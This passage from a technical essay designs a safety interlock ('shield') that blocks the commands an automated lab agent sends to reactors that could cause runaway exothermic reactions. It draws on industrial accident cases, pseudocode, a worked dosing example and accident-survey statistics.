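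Engineers can sometimes make the prediction in advance and turn it into a simpler rule. The European Commission also describes the explosion of a 70 m³ acrylic acid tank at Himeji, Japan, in 2012. Staff had filled the tank without starting the circulation to its top, and the stagnant liquid there stayed hot, reacted and began to polymerise. The plant already had a rule that large volumes needed this circulation, but it appeared on a single panel 15 metres from the technician's station. A shield could enforce the rule without simulating acrylic acid, by refusing to fill the tank past a set level until a flowmeter detected the circulation.

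### When blocking the next command is too late

Blocking a command helps only if the material already in the vessel cannot exceed a limit by itself. Stopping the feed at the French plant after 500 litres of halide left the hazard in place. At Synthron, there were no dangerous commands left to block once the initiator was in. At Cork, blocking the next dose would also have been too late once the operators noticed the missing acetone and the rising temperature.

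The next dangerous command may be to open a vessel rather than to dose it. Gyenes and Carson describe an accident at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001. Staff abandoned a start-up after about an hour, but by then an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic had gone into a waste tank. It kept reacting and decomposing, and the gas made it foam into the vent pipes, where it hardened. Twelve hours after the start-up attempt, three operators began to unbolt the cover, unaware that the tank was under pressure. The cover blew off and killed them. A shield would have had to keep the tank's record after the process stopped. It would also have had to block the opening until a reliable measurement showed that the pressure had gone, since a plugged gauge can read zero while a tank is still under pressure.

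Restarting a stopped stirrer, the obvious correction, can be just as dangerous because it can mix a large amount of unreacted material at once. Giovannini, Clemente and Claret (2001) mention a 1997 accident at Calais in their French review of uncontrolled reactions, *Recensement des causes de réactions chimiques non contrôlées dans l’industrie*. An operator poured thionyl chloride into diethanolamine while the stirrer was off, and the runaway began when someone started the stirrer after an electrical repair. Barton and Nolan attribute six British runaways to operators who never started the stirrer or started it too late.

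The shield's design also has to account for whoever responds to its alarm. Barton and Nolan report that operators were generally injured while trying to regain control of a reaction. The alarm should indicate whether it is safe to approach the vessel, and if the shield cannot determine this, the alarm should warn people to stay away.

### A minimal shield

The following pseudocode combines the checks for a vessel with one intended exothermic reaction. "Charge" means the full amount of the dosed reactant, and "sign" means any measurement that should change if a step has worked, such as heat after a dose.

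```
FOR EACH VESSEL, KEEP:
  contents    lowest and highest possible amount of each material
  unreacted   highest possible share of the charge still to react
  T           highest plausible temperature of the mixture
  ceiling     lowest temperature at which it boils or decomposes
  status      stirring and cooling: working, failed or unknown
  expected    signs that must appear, each with a deadline

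EVERY FEW SECONDS, WITH OR WITHOUT A COMMAND:
  update contents, T and status from the sensors
  reacted   = lowest estimate of reaction heat so far
              / highest estimate of heat from the whole charge
  unreacted = highest share added - reacted
  if the mixture needs stirring or cooling and lacks it,
  or a sign is overdue:
      stop reactant feeds and heaters; call a chemist

WHEN A COMMAND ARRIVES:
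  if it only stops a reactant feed or a heater: allow
  if a required material or earlier step is unconfirmed: block
  if a sign is overdue: block

  trial = copy of the record with the command's worst effect
  if trial lacks stirring or cooling that the mixture needs: block
  if heat from all approved doses exceeds tested cooling: block

  Tcf = trial.T + trial.unreacted x highest temperature rise
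        x (final mass / lowest present mass)
  if Tcf exceeds trial.ceiling: block
  if the mixture at Tcf could run away before staff respond: block

  save the worst effect; add the new sign and deadline; allow
```

The shield needs a loop that runs without commands because a stirrer can fail or a deadline can pass while the agent is idle. It also needs to run on its own computer, with direct control of the pumps and heaters, so that it still works if the agent crashes.

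The worst effect of a dose is that the whole amount enters and none of it reacts. The worst effect of releasing an interlock includes everything that the interlock would switch off. A shield that assumes these effects blocks even the normal batches of a process like Synthron's. Allowing them would require a tested model of the reaction rate and probably an independent means of stopping the reaction.

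The record changes differently for each command.

| Command | Change on approval | Change after measurement | If no measurement arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add reactant | Count the whole dose as unreacted | Subtract what has demonstrably reacted | Keep the whole dose |
| Add solvent | None | Add the measured gain in weight | Treat the solvent as missing |
| Drain the vessel | Subtract the solvent, keep the reactant | Correct the amounts from weight and composition | Keep the cautious amounts |
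| Heat | Assume the mixture reaches the setpoint | Use the reading if it is higher | Keep the setpoint |
| Cool | None | Use the lower reading | Keep the earlier temperature |
| Stop a feed | None | Replace the planned dose with the delivered amount | Keep the whole planned dose |
| Wait | None | Renew the evidence | Let old readings expire |

A pump's own report is not enough to show what it delivered. ARIA's *Les emballements de réaction* (2017) attributes some runaway reactions in France to faulty or badly set pumps that delivered the wrong quantities.

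For most unknown values, the shield can assume the more dangerous end of the plausible range, such as the highest heat of reaction or the lowest cooling capacity. But some quantities are dangerous at both ends. The European Commission's list of initiating events includes both high and low catalyst concentration, and both high and low flow. Too little catalyst can delay the start of a reaction, while too much can release the heat too quickly. For these quantities, the shield should run its tests at both ends. If nobody can give a range, it should block the command until someone measures the value.

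A shield also needs a tolerance for each expected sign. *Fault Detection in the Green Chemical Process* (Dakkoune, Hassimi and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations of a 1.2-litre batch reactor in which an operator had loaded the wrong amount of reactant or left copper contamination. The detection software raised an alarm after several consecutive temperature readings above a threshold set just over the normal course. At the best setting, detection took 86 seconds on average, in a reaction that needed about half an hour to reach its highest temperature. A wider tolerance caused fewer false alarms but missed more faults. The software looked only for excess heat, so a shield would also need a threshold below the normal course to detect a reaction that had not started.

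The pseudocode leaves out gas, which needs a similar limit on pressure, and it treats every side reaction as part of the ceiling. If several reactions run in one vessel, the shield would need to track the unreacted amount for each separately.

### Nine commands and a failed stirrer

Suppose a flask holds 100 g of one reactant at 25 °C. The recipe calls for 300 g of solvent and then five 20 g doses of the other reactant. Complete reaction would heat the finished 500 g mixture by at most 90 K, and the temperature limit is 70 °C. The shield predicts heat within 30 minutes of the first dose. A per-command filter that allows 300 g of solvent, 20 g doses and temperatures up to 40 °C would pass every command in this table.

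| Minute | Command or event | Worst Tcf | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add 300 g of solvent | | Allows it, but the weight rises by only 150 g |
| 5 | Add dose 1 | 58 °C | Blocks it because solvent is missing |
| 10 | Add 150 g of solvent | | Allows it, and the weight confirms it |
| 15 | Add dose 1 | 46 °C | Allows it and expects heat by minute 45 |
| 20 | Add dose 2 | 66 °C | Allows it |
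| 25 | Heat to 35 °C | 76 °C | Blocks it |
| 30 | Add dose 3 | 84 °C | Blocks it |
| 40 | The reaction starts | | Begins to credit the heat |
| 45 | Add dose 3 | 59 °C | Allows it |
| 46 | The stirrer fails halfway through the dose | 50 °C | Stops the pump and calls a chemist |
| 50 | Restart the stirrer | 50 °C | Blocks it until the chemist approves |

At minute 5, the temperature test alone would have allowed the dose, because Tcf would have reached only 58 °C even with half the solvent missing. But the missing solvent could also have lowered the ceiling, as it did at Cork, so the shield has to check the contents separately.

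By minute 45, the mixture is at 30 °C and the heat balance shows that at least three quarters of the first two doses have reacted. At most 10% of the charge is therefore unreacted, which is low enough to allow the third dose. If no heat had appeared by then, the shield would have called a chemist while Tcf, the temperature the mixture would reach if cooling failed, was still 66 °C, provided nothing else had warmed the flask.

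After the stirrer fails, the calculated Tcf is well below the ceiling. But the last 10 g may have formed a separate layer, which the formula doesn't account for. Restarting the stirrer could make that layer react suddenly and eject hot liquid, even if the mixture's average temperature stayed safe. Waiting is also risky, because the jacket cools an unstirred mixture poorly. The chemist has to choose between restarting and waiting, and a second thermometer near the surface would help.

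### What accident surveys count

Surveys of industrial runaways give a rough idea of which failures recur. Barton and Nolan assigned a prime cause to 169 of the 189 British incidents in their survey. Giovannini and colleagues reviewed French and foreign literature. In the table, mischarging means adding the wrong material or the wrong amount, or adding material at the wrong rate or time.

| Cause | Barton and Nolan, 1962–1987 | Giovannini and colleagues, 2001 |
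|---|---|---|
| Mischarging | 21% | 20.5% |
| Poor knowledge of the chemistry | 20% | 17% |
| Temperature control | 19% | 16.5% |
| Maintenance | 15% | 15% |
| Mixing | 10% | 12% |
| Raw material quality | 9% | 6.5% |
| Individual human error | 6% | 11% |

The British figure for temperature control is what remains after subtracting the other causes. The French figure for knowledge of the chemistry combines missing process information with poor knowledge of the safe operating range. The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the French review draws partly on the same British incidents.

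Of the 35 British cases of mischarging, 12 involved overcharging, eight too rapid an addition, five the wrong material and four the wrong sequence. A per-command limit on flow could have addressed the rapid additions if a pump had controlled them. Detecting overcharging often requires a running total, and detecting a wrong sequence requires a record of earlier steps. The four wrong-sequence cases were about 2% of the classified British incidents, and the French review gives the same share. This figure may understate hazards of order, because missing solvent and late starts can fall under other headings.

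The proportions also change over time. Of the 44 incidents with known causes from 1985 to 1987, mischarging accounted for 32% and temperature control for only 9%. The annual number of reports rose from three to 28 over the same period, which Barton and Nolan attribute mainly to new reporting rules.

Newer surveys tend to classify causes by who or what was responsible. *Causes and consequences of thermal runaway incidents* (Saada, Patel and Saha, 2015) linked about 77% of British runaways from 1988 to 2013 to operator errors, management failures and poorly organised procedures. *Risk analysis of French chemical industry* (Dakkoune, Vernières-Hassimi and colleagues, 2018) found that operator error was the main cause of 169 events of all kinds from 1974 to 2014. *Thermal runaway incidents* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese survey of 271 runaways, also found that operator error was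 the largest cause, at 35.4%.

An operator who adds too much reagent counts under mischarging in one survey and may count under operator error in another, so these figures do not show that operators became less careful after 1987. The older categories are more useful for designing a shield because they identify what went wrong in the vessel, and because "operator error" has no clear equivalent when an agent chooses the commands.

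Saada and colleagues report that deaths rose by about 325% from the earlier period, although there were fewer incidents. If their baseline is the four deaths that Barton and Nolan counted, the later total is 17. A single severe explosion could account for much of that increase.

### From a plant to a flask

None of these percentages gives the probability of an accident in an automated laboratory. Barton and Nolan point out that comparing processes would require the number of reactors, the tonnage produced and data on unreported near misses. The surveys also leave out runaways that a fixed limit prevented, so they understate the value of per-command filters.

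Etchells's *Why Reactions Run Away* reports that ordinary laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts per kilogram for each degree above its surroundings, compared with about 0.5 for a 2.5 m³ reactor. If a reaction releases a steady 20 watts per kilogram, the flask settles 3 to 7 degrees above the room. The large reactor would have to be 40 degrees warmer than its surroundings to lose the same heat, and the reaction would speed up long before that. Cooling failure and slow self-heating are therefore probably less common causes of accidents in small flasks than in large reactors. A sudden reaction of accumulated reagent is still dangerous, because the flask has little time to lose heat.

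Heat loss also makes the shield's estimate of how much has reacted less certain. Suppose a flask stays 5 K above room temperature for 20 minutes, and its mixture has a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram and kelvin. At the heat-loss rates that Etchells gives, the lost heat would have warmed the mixture by 9 to 18 K. If the whole charge can cause a rise of 90 K, between 10% and 20% of it could have reacted. The shield should count only 10% as reacted until someone has calibrated the flask with a heater of known power.

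A temperature limit that is safe in a flask may be unsafe in a larger vessel. Etchells describes an explosion of a material that had decomposed between 270 and 299 °C in published laboratory tests. Later investigation indicated that it would decompose at 153 °C on the plant scale. When an agent optimises a reaction in a small flask and then passes the recipe to a larger reactor, it must not pass on the shield's temperature limits as well.

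Novelty probably shifts the causes in the other direction. The Huddersfield factory had run its process for years, whereas an exploring agent may change the reagents every day. Poor knowledge of the chemistry, which caused 20% of the accidents in the British survey, could then cause a larger share. Hare, Goff and Holroyd (2015), in *Learning from Dangerous Occurrences in the Chemical Industries*, examined 21 British runaway or chemical-reaction incidents from 2007 to 2013 and found that poor hazard analysis was a significant underlying cause. They suggest this may be because an accurate assessment needs specialist experiments. A laboratory that tests dozens of new mixtures a week is unlikely to run those experiments for each one.

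Automation also changes people's exposure. Eleven of the injuries in Barton and Nolan's survey, one of them fatal, occurred while workers were adding ingredients by hand. A robot removes people from that task, but its software and sensors can fail. The French accident database contains enough accidents caused or worsened by automated control systems to warrant a separate study (ARIA, 2015).

The surveys are more useful for designing tests than for estimating probabilities. A laboratory could simulate each of the European Commission's 29 initiating events, such as reactant that pools during start-up or separates into its own layer, and check whether the shield stops the feed in time. It could also count its own overdue reactions, blocked doses and mismatches between pumps and balances. Hare and colleagues similarly studied dangerous occurrences because they are much more numerous than major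 accidents. If the shield logs every dose, the laboratory would also know the total number of additions and could calculate how often each problem occurs with its own equipment and chemistry.
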